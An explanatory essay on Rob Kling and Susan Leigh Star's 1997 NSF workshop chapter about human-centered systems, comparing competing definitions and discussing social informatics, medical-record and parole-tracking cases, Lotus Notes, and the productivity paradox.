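# Rob Kling and Susan Leigh Star on Human-Centered Systems

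## The 1997 workshop and the chapter

A human-centered system is a computer system whose makers design and judge it by what it does for people. The phrase caught on in the mid-1990s among the American agencies that fund computing research, and in February 1997 the National Science Foundation (NSF) held a workshop on what research it should cover. Seven people, led by the computer scientist Rob Kling and the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, wrote Chapter 5 of the workshop's report. The chapter, *Human Centered Systems in the Perspective of Organizational and Social Informatics* (Kling, Star and colleagues, 1997), approached the subject through social informatics, roughly the study of how people design and use information technology in particular institutions and cultures, and of the consequences.

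Almost nobody objects to human-centered computing as an aim, but people disagree about what it requires. It might require only a screen that a tired nurse can read, or it might also require the hospital to give the nurse time to learn the program and someone to call when it fails. A research agency that adopts the narrower reading will fund rather different people from one that adopts the wider reading.

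### The authors

Kling (1944–2003) earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Stanford, then spent his career studying what happened after organizations bought computers. He taught at the University of California, Irvine, for 23 years and moved in 1996 to Indiana University, where he directed the Center for Social Informatics. He criticized the computer industry's promises on principle. In *On Rob Kling*, Robbin and Day explore the moral basis of that stance, as well as his theories and methods.

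Star (1954–2010) was a sociologist of work, classification and infrastructure. She is best known for the idea of a "boundary object", a thing or concept that several groups can use in their own ways but still recognize as the same thing. She taught in Irvine's computer science department from 1987 to 1990, while Kling was at the university, and by 1997 was at the University of Illinois library school.

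One of Star's studies illustrates what she brought to the chapter. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) followed a shared information system for biologists between 1991 and 1994. The developers had done well by the ordinary tests of good interface design. They had assessed the biologists' needs at length and collected their feedback, and users reported high satisfaction with the system and its interface. But many users still had trouble signing on and using it, and many moved their information exchange to the World Wide Web.

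Five others contributed to the chapter. Sara Kiesler, a social psychologist, was studying how ordinary households used the Internet. Paul Attewell, a sociologist, had written about office practices that use up the time computers save. Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner, worked with her on classification and infrastructure. Phil Agre had moved from artificial intelligence research to the social study of computing. Celestine Ntuen was an engineer who worked on human-machine systems.

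### Federal interest in "human-centered" systems

Seven months before the workshop, four NSF staff members, writing in a personal capacity, argued for federal funding in an article for a European research newsletter. In *Human-Centered Information Systems*, Strong, Chien and colleagues (1996) noted forecasts of computers 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than those of the day. They found few organized research programs on how individuals, groups and communities would get useful information from them. They also pointed to large military, corporate and educational systems that had failed in use. People had blamed many of these failures on "operator error", but the four thought this label hid ignorance of how people and organizations deal with computers.

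They proposed five areas of research:

- representation, or better ways of presenting information so that people can use it
- interactivity among people, software and information environments
- cognition, which took in computer models of language and learning
- corpora, the organized collections of speech, text and other material that people search and programs learn from
- agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, together with the tools and test sites for building them

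The projects that Strong and colleagues listed under these headings were mostly about speech and language, including speech recognition, machine translation, text summarization and modeling the hesitations and false starts in ordinary talk. This is unsurprising, since the two "human-centred" initiatives that the NSF had already run with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, were both about human language. But the article blames failures partly on ignorance about organizations, and none of its five areas is about organizations. A chapter on organizational and social informatics would help fill that obvious gap in the draft agenda, whether or not that was why the workshop's organizers included one.

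The NSF was asking related questions elsewhere. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a committee at the NSF's request. The committee worked through the spring and summer of 1996 and held its own two-day workshop in August. The National Research Council (1997) published the outcome as *More Than Screen Deep*, a report on interfaces that every citizen could use. The committee worried that networks were spreading to people of very different abilities, and that nobody knew how easily all of them would be able to use the networks.

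### The workshop and its report

The workshop's full title was "Human-Centered Systems: Information, Interactivity, and Intelligence". Talbert (1997) reported in *Toward human-centered systems* that the workshop's recommendations would help set the agenda for one of five elements in a new federal initiative on high-performance computing. The common wish in the areas Talbert covered (visualization, virtual reality and interface design) was for unobtrusive environments where people could work together naturally and efficiently.

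Participants' position papers were online before the meeting. On February 3 a University of Colorado class got them as homework, in an assignment headed *Human-Centered Systems* (1997). The students had to identify the main contributions of two papers they chose, and relate the NSF's use of "human-centered" to its use in "Norman's book", presumably one by the psychologist and design writer Donald Norman. So the phrase was already in use outside the NSF, and the instructor thought the two uses different enough to be worth comparing.

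At the workshop, participants split into breakout groups. The first group's topic was "Information in Context", and its report, *Serving Human Needs Through Human Centered Systems* by Lesk, Wiederhold and colleagues, gives a fair sense of what a sympathetic technical group wanted. It lists seventeen attendees from universities, companies such as Microsoft and Bellcore, and government bodies including the NSF and DARPA. The list does not include Kling, Star or their five co-authors on the chapter.

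The group complained that the field had too often concentrated on hardware and remained detached from the people involved, and it offered a four-point definition of a human-centered system built around the tasks people need to do. In its leading example, a patient arrives at an emergency room anywhere in the country, and within fifteen seconds the staff can see the latest test results on a screen, even if another hospital did the tests, along with effective treatments for similar cases and their risks. The patient's own doctor then joins the discussion remotely. The group saw similar opportunities in education, satellite imagery, manufacturing, the federal budget, crime prevention and disaster relief.

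Lesk and colleagues asked the NSF for test beds, such as standard packages of images on which researchers could try out image search. They also asked for competitions like TREC, in which research teams run their search software on the same documents and compare scores. They wanted research on evaluation and metrics, and help finding communities willing to take part in experiments.

These are sensible requests, and the group did consider the social side. It called for training that drew on psychology, business and communications as well as computer science, and it named privacy and cost as obstacles to shared medical records. Still, nearly everything on its list would help someone build or measure a tool. The emergency room scenario also depends on rival hospitals agreeing to share records, on somebody entering the data properly, and on doctors having a reason to take a call about a patient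 in another city. The NSF would learn very little about these conditions from a competition modeled on TREC.

Thomas Huang, a University of Illinois engineer who was in Lesk and Wiederhold's group, edited the full report with James Flanagan. Indiana University's Center for Social Informatics issued Kling and Star's chapter separately in 1997 as working paper WP-97-04. The chapter reached a wider audience in 1998, when *Computers and Society*, the newsletter of the computing profession's special interest group on social questions, reprinted it (volume 28, number 1, pages 22–29). The Indiana record lists all seven authors, but bibliographies credit the reprint to Kling and Star alone, which is why later writers usually treat it as a paper by two people.

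### The comparison with digital libraries

Kling and his co-authors open the chapter with another label, "digital libraries". They write that the term became popular in 1993, when three federal agencies (the NSF, NASA and the Pentagon's research agency) made it the focus of a $24 million research program. Many computer scientists in artificial intelligence, information retrieval or user interfaces who had not previously been concerned with library design became keenly interested. The more entrepreneurial among them organized conferences, and a new field soon formed.

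Other accounts differ slightly. According to the reference article *Digital library*, the program was worth $24.4 million and became visible in 1994, with awards to six universities. The name and the money arrived before anyone had settled what a digital library was. Hoke, in *Research Initiative Aims To Bring The Digital Library Closer To Reality*, a news report on the launch, called it an "as yet ill-defined and largely unrealized concept". Carnegie Mellon University received $4.8 million under the program to build a digital video library of mathematics and science material, with the telephone company Bell Atlantic among its partners. This project was quite different from the daily work of most librarians at the time.

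The term "human-centered" followed a similar pattern. When an agency attaches money to a phrase, researchers in nearby fields have good reason to start using it, and it comes to mean whatever they were already doing. By early 1997, funding for human-centered systems was in prospect, and specialists in speech, visualization and virtual reality had their proposals ready. If nobody else helped define the term, a human-centered system would turn out to be one with good speech recognition and a good display. Kling and Star also had a stake in the definition, since a wider one would put the money within reach of research like their own.

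The digital libraries program did achieve a lot, though. Work at Stanford, one of the six universities, led to the founding of Google. Roughly a decade after the chapter appeared, Bearman reviewed the subject in *Digital Libraries*, describing the digital library as a reasonably mature service and asking who used it and how well it worked. Funding research under a vague label can produce a real field, but it doesn't guarantee that the field will study what its name refers to, which is a fairly serious problem for a program with "human" in its title.

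### Social and organizational informatics

Kling and Star's own field also had a new name, "social informatics". According to Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter*, the name came out of a 1996 workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the social aspects of digital libraries. Several researchers there found that they had no good name for the kind of research they were discussing. Some called it "social analysis of computing", others "social impacts of computing" or "behavioral information systems research", and the studies were scattered across the journals of several disciplines, where outsiders were unlikely to find them. The researchers chose "social informatics" because it was the least offensive candidate. Star used the term early, in a 1996 review with Ann Bishop called "Social Informatics for Digital Libraries".

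At a second NSF workshop, held in the fall of 1997 on organizational and social informatics, participants formally defined social informatics as an interdisciplinary field that studies how people design information and communication technologies, what they use them for and what effects they have, taking into account how the technologies interact with their institutional and cultural settings. Because of that last requirement, a survey that only counts Internet users falls outside the field, as Kling points out, although a researcher in the field might make good use of the numbers. He compares social informatics to urban studies and gerontology, which are held together by a shared subject rather than a single method.

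An old argument about management shows why attention to context is useful. When companies began to computerize, some analysts predicted that executives would see every detail of the shop floor and that power would move to the top, while others predicted that it would spread outward. Researchers found that some organizations had centralized with the new technology and others had decentralized. Kling concludes that questions like "what do computers do to organizations?" had no answer, and that the useful questions were about the conditions under which each outcome occurred. He calls the failure of technological determinism, the belief that a technology has fixed social effects, one of the field's most durable findings.

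Organizational informatics is the part of social informatics that studies computing inside organizations. It is the older and better-developed part because most computers in the 1970s and 1980s were in organizations. Kling had been promoting it under that name since at least 1993, when he argued that academic computer science should make it a key area of research and teaching. That argument also began from a large federal program. Congress was putting almost two billion dollars into high-performance computing on the promise of social and economic benefits, and Kling thought many computer science graduates needed some skill in analyzing the organizations that were supposed to deliver those benefits.

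Kling acknowledged the limits of a new name. One colleague elsewhere was delighted with "social informatics" because he had never managed to describe his interests briefly when he was looking for a professorship. But Kling expected others whose research fitted the term to resist it, because it would not help them compete for money and good students within their own disciplines.

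## What "human-centered" means

The February 1997 workshop produced two definitions of a human-centered system. Lesk and colleagues wrote one in their breakout group, and Kling and colleagues wrote the other in their chapter. The definitions have four parts each and overlap, but a design team could satisfy either one without satisfying the other.

### The task-based criteria

By the breakout group's definition, a system is human-centered if:

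- its designers have analyzed the human tasks that it aids
- someone monitors its performance "in terms of human benefits"
- its design takes account of human skills
- it adapts easily as people's needs change

In the group's examples, an emergency-room doctor and a home-health nurse need the same patient's information in different forms, and a police officer on the beat can use quick, uncertain data that a prosecutor could not use. The group also complained that engineers knew too little about people's skills. Engineers knew how far an average person and someone at the 95th percentile could reach, but they had no comparable figures for how well people take in information or make sense of a complex screen. The information scientist Christine Borgman had found that a quarter of Stanford students had great difficulty learning one library program, which was not new. The group wanted software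 to adjust to people faster than people can learn its quirks, because if a program takes a year to master, the job will have changed by then.

Benefits are harder to measure because better health care and lower crime take a long time to show. The group therefore proposed quicker substitutes, such as how fast people can reach remote sources and how relevant and clear the results are. Researchers would then check that these substitutes correlate with the social benefits. The plan is sound, although the checking is the step a busy project is most likely to skip. The list also doesn't specify who does the monitoring or whose benefits count. Elsewhere, the text describes the people who need evaluations as "potential adopters", which in a hospital probably means the management and not the patients.

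The list is more than a product checklist, though, because the group wrote that a human-centered system "is the result of a human centered process" and that feedback had to come from everyone, from technical support staff to the people whom the information affects. The group did not explain how those people would give feedback, or what anyone would have to do in response.

### The chapter's four requirements

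Kling and colleagues ask designers to analyze the complexity of the social organization that will use the system. This includes the "varied social units that structure work and information", a phrase Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, quotes from the information science literature. The units are organizations, teams and communities, each with its own ways of doing things. A task analysis of a nurse giving a drug would cover reading the order, giving the dose and recording it. An analysis of social units would also include the pharmacy, the night shift and the clerk who chases missing signatures.

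Kling had already drawn a similar distinction in *Digital Library Design for Usability* (Kling and Elliott, 1994), which separated interface usability from organizational usability. This is roughly the difference between a program that is easy to operate and one that suits the place where people operate it. *Transparency At Different Levels of Scale*, an essay on information systems and social worlds, argues more broadly that as these systems reach more people, scholars have to scale up concepts that they used to treat as individual or psychological.

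The chapter also requires that human-centeredness be treated as a process, not an attribute of a product, and that stakeholders help evaluate the system's benefit as part of that process. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a system's effects, whether or not they operate it. A manufacturer therefore cannot certify a program as human-centered before shipping it, and the same program might be human-centered in one hospital but not in another.

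The breakout group also wanted feedback from the people a system affects, but its aim was to keep the system effective. For example, a patient might report that her record shows the wrong blood type. Kling and Star's process would also let her help decide whether faster access to her record was worth the loss of privacy.

A human-centered system must also have an architecture that reflects a realistic relationship between people and machines. "Architecture" here means the system's basic plan, including what the software does and what it leaves to people. This is the vaguest of the four requirements. A realistic plan presumably allows for staff who get interrupted, improvise and correct the machine's mistakes, while an unrealistic one depends on complete records and strict adherence to procedure. The breakout group wanted machines to be tools rather than substitutes, and preferred human-centered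 systems to human-like ones. But this is a view about what machines should do, and a designer who holds it can still be wrong about how people work.

Finally, the system's purpose and intended audience should be an explicit part of its design, evaluation and use. *Human-Centered Vs. User-Centered Approaches to Information System Design* (Gasson, 2003) describes a company that wanted to buy a factory automation system its shop-floor workers could control. It found none on the market. Designers had assumed that managers wanted workers to have less autonomy, so they built the systems to stop workers from "tampering" with the production settings. If vendors had been required to state this purpose openly, buyers could at least have disputed it.

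### Who wrote the task-based criteria

The task-based criteria probably came from the breakout group, although at least one popular online reference work credits them to Kling and colleagues. The list appears in the group's own text, directly after a sentence that begins "In our view", and none of the chapter's authors was in the group. The group cites one of its members, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, for the point about feedback, but it cites nobody for the list.

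The version attributed to Kling differs from the group's by a few small words. Most likely, the chapter restated the group's list before setting out its own requirements, and a later summarizer credited both to the same people.

A reader who mistakes the task-based criteria for Kling and Star's own definition will conclude that they also defined human-centered systems by tasks and skills, when their requirements go well beyond these.

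### Users, humans and the European tradition

User-centered design starts from the needs and abilities of the person operating the system. People often use "user-centered" and "human-centered" interchangeably. For example, some specialists based their discussions of user-centered design on the international standard for "human centred" design of interactive systems, which was still a draft in the late 1990s.

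Gasson thinks that the confusion does damage. In her account, user-centered methods aim at "problem closure", which means that somebody has already decided what technical problem to solve and the designers look for the most usable solution. She makes this criticism even of methods with a reputation for taking people seriously, including interaction design and agile software development. She compares information systems to refrigerators, which everyone knows hum, so nobody questions the cooling technology that causes the noise. Designers of information systems likewise place functions wherever it makes technical sense and consider usability afterwards. By then, the earlier decisions may limit how people can do their work.

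Gasson holds that human-centered designers have to ask both "What can be produced?", a question of technical feasibility, and "What should be produced?", a question of social desirability. Chancellor calls this perhaps the most straightforward definition of the term and credits it to Gasson, who had cited earlier writers for it. To keep both questions open, Gasson proposes a "dual-cycle" model, in which designers investigate the organization's problem while building a solution and do not treat the initial goals as fixed. On a later web page, *Human-Centered Design of Organizational Information Systems*, Gasson similarly complains that designers using user-centered approaches seldom question a technology's purpose or its role in people's work.

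Both workshop definitions go beyond user-centered design, but not equally far. The task-based criteria cover tasks and skills, as user-centered design does, and also benefits. But analyzing "the human tasks that the system is aiding" presupposes that there will be a system. The requirement to state purpose and audience comes closer to Gasson's question about what should be produced, because people can reject a stated purpose.

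Europeans had been arguing about human-centered technology since the 1970s, mainly in connection with factories. The movement drew on Scandinavian experiments in workplace democracy, a German program to humanize work, and the Lucas Plan, a British proposal for socially useful technology. The engineer Mike Cooley used his experience of the Lucas Plan in his book *Architect or Bee?* Karamjit Gill, another leading figure, defined human-centeredness as a technological tradition that "places human need, skill, creativity and potentiality at the center". These writers feared that computers would take the skill out of work. Cooley warned against separating planning from doing, because people who only carry out someone else's plan are badly equipped for the unexpected.

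In its task-based criteria, the breakout group wanted designers to take account of people's skills, and one way to do so is to build a machine that requires hardly any. Cooley would have counted that as a failure. Kling and Star's requirements do not include protecting skill, but their idea of a stakeholder includes people whom a movement centered on the workplace could easily overlook, such as patients and prisoners' families.

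### Medical records in the emergency room

Lesk and colleagues proposed several applications but did not score them against their own list. Their leading example, the fifteen-second medical record, does well on the task-based criteria. Its users are doctors and nurses, and their tasks are reasonably clear. Evaluators can time the system and later check whether more patients recover. Helping the patient is a human benefit even though she may be unconscious and never touch the computer.

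The problem starts at another hospital, where someone had to enter the patient's test results in a form that strangers could use. The people who benefit from a system may not be the people who do the work, and *Human-Computer Interaction*, a standard textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, lists this among the organizational problems that designers must consider. Designers who study only the emergency room will not find the records clerk, however careful they are. If they also analyze the organizations involved, they ought to find her and ask who pays for her time.

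The organizations also want different things. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) summarizes the conflicts in American health care. Payers have to keep costs down, while providers have to maximize revenue. Insurers want to shift risk onto providers and consumers, who both want protection from catastrophic costs. Even if they all agree on a specification, individual hospitals and doctors can join or leave afterwards and follow private business policies that nobody foresaw.

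Suppose an insurer asks to search the emergency records for expensive patients. The task-based criteria give no clear reason to refuse, because the insurer has a task and lower premiums would be a human benefit. If the hospitals had declared that the records were for treating patients and that the audience was clinical staff, the insurer would be asking for a change of purpose, and patients could object on that ground. The breakout group wanted health care personnel to control the records and named privacy as a challenge, but the definition includes neither point.

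The chapter's requirements are also incomplete, because they don't require the record to appear in time to save the patient. Stakeholders would no doubt complain about a system that took ten minutes, but the breakout group had set a numerical target that engineers could work toward.

### Tracking people on parole

For crime prevention, Lesk and colleagues suggested electronically tracking convicted criminals, "especially parolees". They argued that most juveniles and non-felony offenders would be better off at work with a tracker than locked up. They recognized that the subject required tact and psychological and legal expertise as well as technical skill. Their argument works for people who would otherwise be in jail, but parolees are already out, so a tracker may be an extra burden for them unless it leads parole boards to release people sooner.

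The obvious user is the parole officer. An officer's tasks include knowing where people are and noticing violations, and a system with an accurate map, clear alerts and adjustable settings would help with both. If crime fell, the department could report a human benefit. The system could therefore meet all four task-based criteria even if parolees kept losing their jobs because of false alarms. The group's remark about feedback from affected people covers parolees, but the four criteria do not mention them.

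A parolee who wears a tracker all day isn't quite a user in the ordinary sense. Chancellor describes the same difficulty with facial recognition at airports, where the usual candidates for "user" are the traveler and the customs agent. But the camera may also recognize someone in the background, the software was trained on photographs of people who may never have consented, and some travelers refuse to take part. With a tracker, the additional people would include the parolee's employer and anyone who lives at her address.

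Kling and Star's definition includes all these people and gives them a part in judging the benefit, and there is some reason to expect their input to be useful. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, cite research on software that makes predictions for child-welfare agencies, which found that involving parents gave a fuller understanding of the software's possible shortcomings. Parolees are in a similar position to parents under investigation, since an official with power over them reads the software's output. But a parolee is unlikely to speak freely about the tracker to the officer who can send her back to prison, so a department could hold consultations and learn very little.

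Requiring an explicit purpose makes the biggest difference in this case, because the same device could help people complete their parole or catch violations sooner. If the department wants to help people finish parole, the device could remind the wearer of an appointment or warn her that she is approaching a forbidden street. If the department wants to catch violations, the device could stay silent and alert the officer when the wearer enters that street. An analysis of the officer's tasks would fit both designs equally well, but the difference would matter a great deal to the parolee.

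### The missing pass mark

One objection to Kling and Star's definition is that nobody can tell when a system has met it, because it describes a process and sets no standard for passing. A funding agency choosing between two proposals can compare response times, but it can't easily compare how much each proposal involves stakeholders. The definition also includes no rule for settling disputes among stakeholders, and both of the applications above involve many of them.

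Ajmani and colleagues find a sharper version of this problem in value-sensitive design, a method that defines stakeholders as everyone who interacts with a system or its output, or is affected by either. Taken literally, this definition would include the owner of a for-profit prison in the design process. They consider this absurd and argue that nothing in the concept excludes prison owners, though they don't accuse researchers of inviting them. Kling and Star's definition has the same problem with the parole tracker, because a prison owner who earns more when parolees return has a definite interest in how the tracker works.

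When there is no rule about whose view prevails, the people with the most power tend to decide. Gasson studied a user-centered project in which the technical and non-technical participants disagreed about which goals were legitimate. The developers controlled the implementation and, to a considerable extent, subverted the project's original intentions, even though its formal goals never changed. This is evidence from only one project.

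The best reply is that the task-based criteria have the same weakness and make it harder to see. They don't say how much benefit is enough either, and the fifteen-second figure comes from one scenario, not from the definition. When benefits to different people conflict, whoever monitors the system settles the conflict by choosing what to measure, possibly without noticing.

Kling and Star's definition at least allows for clear failures. An outsider can check whether a department has stated the tracker's purpose and whether parolees had any part in evaluating it. The outsider can also ask whether the parolees' judgment could have changed anything. Chancellor argues that human-centered work on machine learning must include the option of not building the system, and that communities should have room to refuse it. If the department will buy the tracker whatever parolees say, they are not really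 helping to judge its benefit.

If the tracker's stated purpose is to help people complete parole, the evaluation also doesn't need to count the prison owner's lost revenue, even though the tracker affects him. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to choose the purpose, and in practice it will usually be the agency that pays for the system. Kling and Star's requirements oblige the agency to state its choice openly, but they give the parolee no way to overrule it.

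## Why better technology is not enough

Kling and Star's requirements ask a lot of a design team. A skeptic might reply that if engineers make a program fast, reliable and easy to use, people will find good uses for it without anyone studying their organization. Kling argued against this view throughout the 1990s. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. How much a computer system helps people depends on the work they do, their incentives to use the system and the support they get.
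2. Technical measures, such as speed, accuracy and the number of features, don't cover any of these.
3. Therefore, a system can improve on every technical measure without helping people any more than before.

The steps come from papers that Kling wrote alone, mainly in 1993 and 1999. The chapter has at least the same starting point, since it requires designers to analyze the organization that will use the system.

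The conclusion is fairly modest because it allows that technology still matters. Good incentives won't make up for a network that keeps crashing. The first premise needs the most evidence. Almost everyone agrees that training and incentives matter somewhat, but Kling's argument requires them to matter enough to cancel out a real technical improvement. The second premise is safer. Lesk and colleagues did want to check their quick measures against social goals, including industrial productivity, but engineers who do that are no longer relying on technical measures alone.

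In *Behind the Terminal*, Kling (1993) calls the purely technical way of thinking a "discrete-entity" model. An analyst using this model lists the equipment and the formal tasks, considers each item separately and assumes that support will be available when people need it. Kling imagines a university department where the professors have IBM PCs and 20 Epson dot-matrix printers, while the office staff have Macintoshes and two laser printers. If the department swaps two of the Epsons for laser printers, its inventory improves. But the professors' software may not work properly with laser printers, which would leave them with fewer printers to share. If the department replaces the PCs with more powerful workstations, the professors may lose their database program and end up "hardware rich and software poor".

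Kling's alternative is a "web" model, which has nothing to do with the World Wide Web. The analyst first asks who the main people are, what they actually do and what incentives they have, and then traces the others on whom the system depends. A careful technician would probably have caught the printer problem without this model, but could easily have missed a real case in Kling's later article.

### Lotus Notes at Price Waterhouse

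In 1989 the consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for email, group discussion and shared documents. Its consultants in Boston and Toronto might be working on nearly the same problem but have no easy way to share what they learned. The vice president in charge of information systems thought Notes was so powerful that employees would not need to be persuaded to use it. He worried that showing them examples would limit their imaginations, so the firm simply distributed the program.

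Junior consultants, the largest group of intended users, hardly used Notes. Kling, drawing on research by Wanda Orlikowski, attributes this to the firm's incentives. Firms of this kind reviewed junior consultants every two years and, in the first few rounds, fired about half of them each time. Those who survived could become partners and earn over $300,000 a year. To survive, they had to bill nearly all their time to clients. Learning to use Notes took 20 to 30 hours, and the firm gave them no account to charge for that time. At $150 an hour, a junior consultant would have had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the training.

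Other people in the firm had more reason to try it. Partners had secure jobs and used it modestly. The technology staff found it interesting. Tax specialists in Washington used it heavily to send advice around the country, partly because this showed colleagues that their office was more than an overhead cost.

The cost of learning the program was large compared with the price of the software. If all 10,000 copies had gone to people who billed at $150 an hour, the time they spent learning it would have been worth $30 million to $45 million. The true figure was lower because some users didn't bill clients, but a comparison of software features would not have included any of this cost.

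The case refutes the vice president's prediction. It also counts against the popular idea that young people will pick up any new system without training, since the older partners used Notes more than their juniors did. It is weaker evidence that incentives were the main cause, because the junior consultants also had no examples of colleagues using Notes successfully, and a training account alone might not have persuaded them to use it.

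Kling contrasts Price Waterhouse with Ernst & Young, which by 1997 had set up 22 networks of consultants and assigned someone half-time to each to collect and edit useful material in Notes. This arrangement looks better, but Ernst & Young changed the staffing, content and support all at once, and did so several years later. The comparison is also about how much people used Notes, and heavy use doesn't guarantee better advice for clients.

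Kling's comparison of two scientific journals is somewhat better controlled. Both started online in 1997 with publishing software that worked. One had no editors and let anonymous readers vote on articles. It posted two short articles in its first year and had accepted neither about 18 months after its launch. The other had section editors and put articles through three months of signed public discussion, then confidential review. It accepted five articles in 1997 and received eight submissions in 1998. But a European association of AI researchers backed the successful journal, which must have helped it attract authors.

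### Infrastructure and unseen work

Even people who want to use a system need someone to keep it running. Kling calls the resources behind a working system its "computing infrastructure". These include electricity, space, communication lines, people who can use and repair the equipment, and ways of deciding who gets what. He compares them to New York's sewers, cables and subways, which few people picture when they think of the city's architecture. In a study he did with colleagues, people in groups with well-developed training and advice reported better working lives. Public schools sometimes struggled to use donated computers because they lacked this kind of support.

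In their study of the biologists' information system, Star and Ruhleder asked when something is an infrastructure, rather than what is one. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but a problem to work on for a city planner. People tend to notice infrastructure only when it breaks. The system's developers took networks and workstations for granted, but these could be the main obstacle for a biologist with nobody nearby to help. This explains how people could like the interface and still fail to sign on.

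A laboratory with a network connection and a university help desk has infrastructure according to Kling's list. By Star's test, it has infrastructure only if its biologists can rely on both without interrupting their research. Her test is harder to apply, but it accounts for problems such as a help desk that takes a week to answer.

Some of the work that keeps a system usable is so routine that designers don't see it. In the 1990s, air traffic controllers tracked planes on small strips of paper as well as on screens. When a plane moved into a colleague's airspace, they passed the strip over. A designer who studied only the screens would not have known that a new system had to replace the strips too. Kling cites a report by Gary Stix on IBM's effort in 1993 to automate the strips with a database of 65 fields, which is a lot for someone directing planes in real time. The Federal Aviation Administration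 later abandoned the project at a cost of several hundred million dollars, though the database was probably only one of the reasons it failed.

### The productivity paradox

These cases show how a good system can disappoint people, but not how often. Answering that takes figures covering whole industries or representative samples of firms, and in the early 1990s those figures looked bad. Heavy spending on computers did not show up as higher measured productivity, meaning output per unit of labor, capital and other inputs. This finding was called the productivity paradox, and Indiana University's catalog lists it as one of four subject terms for the chapter by Kling and colleagues.

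The economist Robert Solow said in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson (1993) reports in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* that the computing power delivered to the American economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. According to Attewell (1994), in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, American businesses spent about $61 billion on hardware, $18 billion on software and $75 billion on computer services in 1990. Meanwhile, labor productivity outside farming grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 but only 1.1 percent a year from 1973 to 1996, according to a 1998 source that Kling cites. Kling also gives a rate of 2 to 4 percent for roughly the later period, without a source, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.1 percent figure. The lower figure fits the slowdown he describes.

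The timing alone proves little, because productivity might have slowed for other reasons and might have slowed even more without computers. Attewell replies that neither possibility can explain why industries that invested more in computers tended to improve less, or why firms that spent heavily on them often did no better than similar firms in the same industry. One study of 60 large American and European manufacturing units found no strong productivity gains from computers between 1978 and 1984. Another, of 33 units making valves, found that only routine transaction systems, such as order entry, were associated with better performance. These systems made up 22 percent of the computer spending.

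Paul Osterman's results were less gloomy. He found that a 10 percent increase in an industry's computers went with a 1.8 percent fall in clerical jobs, after allowing for changes in output. The firm-level samples were also small, and a study of 40 or 60 firms can easily miss a moderate effect. Attewell acknowledged this and gave the paradox only "tentative credence", which seems about right for the evidence he had.

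### Where the gains went

Attewell, who helped write the chapter, thought that computers often made individual tasks faster, but that organizations then used up the time saved. His best evidence came from a survey of 187 firms around New York. For 489 computerized tasks with complete data, managers reported that output per worker had risen by an average of 78 percent, but the volume of work had also risen, by 76 percent.

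If the volume had stayed the same, the firms could have done these tasks with about 44 percent fewer people, but with the extra volume they needed only about 1 percent fewer. This calculation is rough because it averages across very different tasks, but it shows that a large technical gain can have almost no effect on staffing.

Some of the extra work was polishing. In an experiment that Attewell describes, people writing on a word processor made nearly five times as many changes as people writing by hand, but their documents were no better. In a study of more than a thousand tax auditors with laptops, the auditors believed the computers improved their work, but their case files showed no gain in quality or speed. In several experiments, managers who could test different scenarios on a spreadsheet made no better decisions, but were convinced that they had.

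Firms also created work for each other. When hospitals and doctors computerized their billing in the early 1970s, they began sending insurers many more duplicate bills. The insurers then bought expensive computers, partly to avoid paying twice for the same treatment. Each purchase made sense for the buyer, but much of the insurers' new computing power went to handling duplicate bills that other computers had caused.

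Attewell's example of a celebrated success is less convincing. American Hospital Supply put ordering terminals in its customers' purchasing departments, and its sales grew from $915 million in 1974 to $3.4 billion in 1984. Its operating expenses stayed at 25 percent of sales, and Attewell concludes that the company grew without becoming more efficient. But the ratio could also have stayed flat if the company had become more efficient and passed the savings on to hospitals through lower prices.

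Attewell's paper drew a standing-room-only crowd when a panel discussed it at a 1992 conference on cooperative computing, according to the panel's report, *The productivity paradox; Why hasn't information technology fulfilled its promise?* A passage from the report, quoted in *Productivity lost*, places the loss of productivity gains "at the social level" rather than the technical one. This summarizes the New York survey well but slightly oversimplifies the whole paper, because Attewell also blamed constant software upgrades, which were partly a technical matter and forced people to relearn their tools every few years. The National Research Council panel that published his paper was more careful. Its *Conclusions* state that productivity gains at one level of an organization do not simply carry over to higher levels.

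The value of the computers depends on whether the additional work was worth doing. If a bank analyzes 76 percent more loans and avoids bad ones, the computers have paid off, even if it employs as many analysts as before. Attewell had good evidence that some of the extra work was worthless, but the survey measured only its volume.

### Delay, measurement and reorganization

The main objection to this argument is that the paradox seemed to disappear. In the second half of the 1990s, American productivity growth rose to well over 2 percent a year. Perhaps computers had needed time. Richard Franke, one of the researchers Attewell reviewed, had found that banks and insurers were getting far less output from each dollar of capital than in the 1950s, but in 1989 he described this as a transition and predicted gains in later decades.

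There may also have been too few computers to make a difference. Issues in Science and Technology's *No Productivity Boom for Workers* estimated that about 60 percent of corporate technology budgets went to replacements and upgrades, so high spending added little to the stock of equipment. The article gave this as a reason to doubt that a boom was coming, but the estimate also suggests a reason for the earlier disappointment that is unrelated to how firms organized their work.

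Measurement error is another possible explanation for the paradox. A bank customer who can withdraw cash at midnight is better off, but the bank often couldn't charge for this, so its measured output barely changed. However, errors could also overstate the benefits of computers. Government statisticians counted faster machines as higher output by computer manufacturers, so national productivity could rise even if no office learned to use the machines better. Correcting the statistics might therefore have made the paradox worse.

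Some economists had found gains even before the recovery was obvious. In *Computing and Social Change*, Gimlin and Rule cite a 1993 study of 380 large firms by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which found that computers contributed substantially to output. Other large studies had conflicting results. In 1998, Brynjolfsson and Hitt got a more useful result by looking at how firms organized their work. As Kling reports, firms that computerized heavily and organized appropriately were more productive than average. Firms that computerized heavily but were unsuitably organized were about 10 percent less productive than the well-organized ones, and less productive even than firms that had computerized less.

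This is the best evidence for Kling's side. If firms only needed time to benefit from computers, the badly organized ones should have been slowly catching up with the others, not falling behind firms with fewer computers. The evidence also suggests that part of the delay was the time firms took to reorganize. But it is only a correlation, and well-managed firms may be good at both computing and organization without one helping the other. Following the same firms before and after they reorganized would be a better test.

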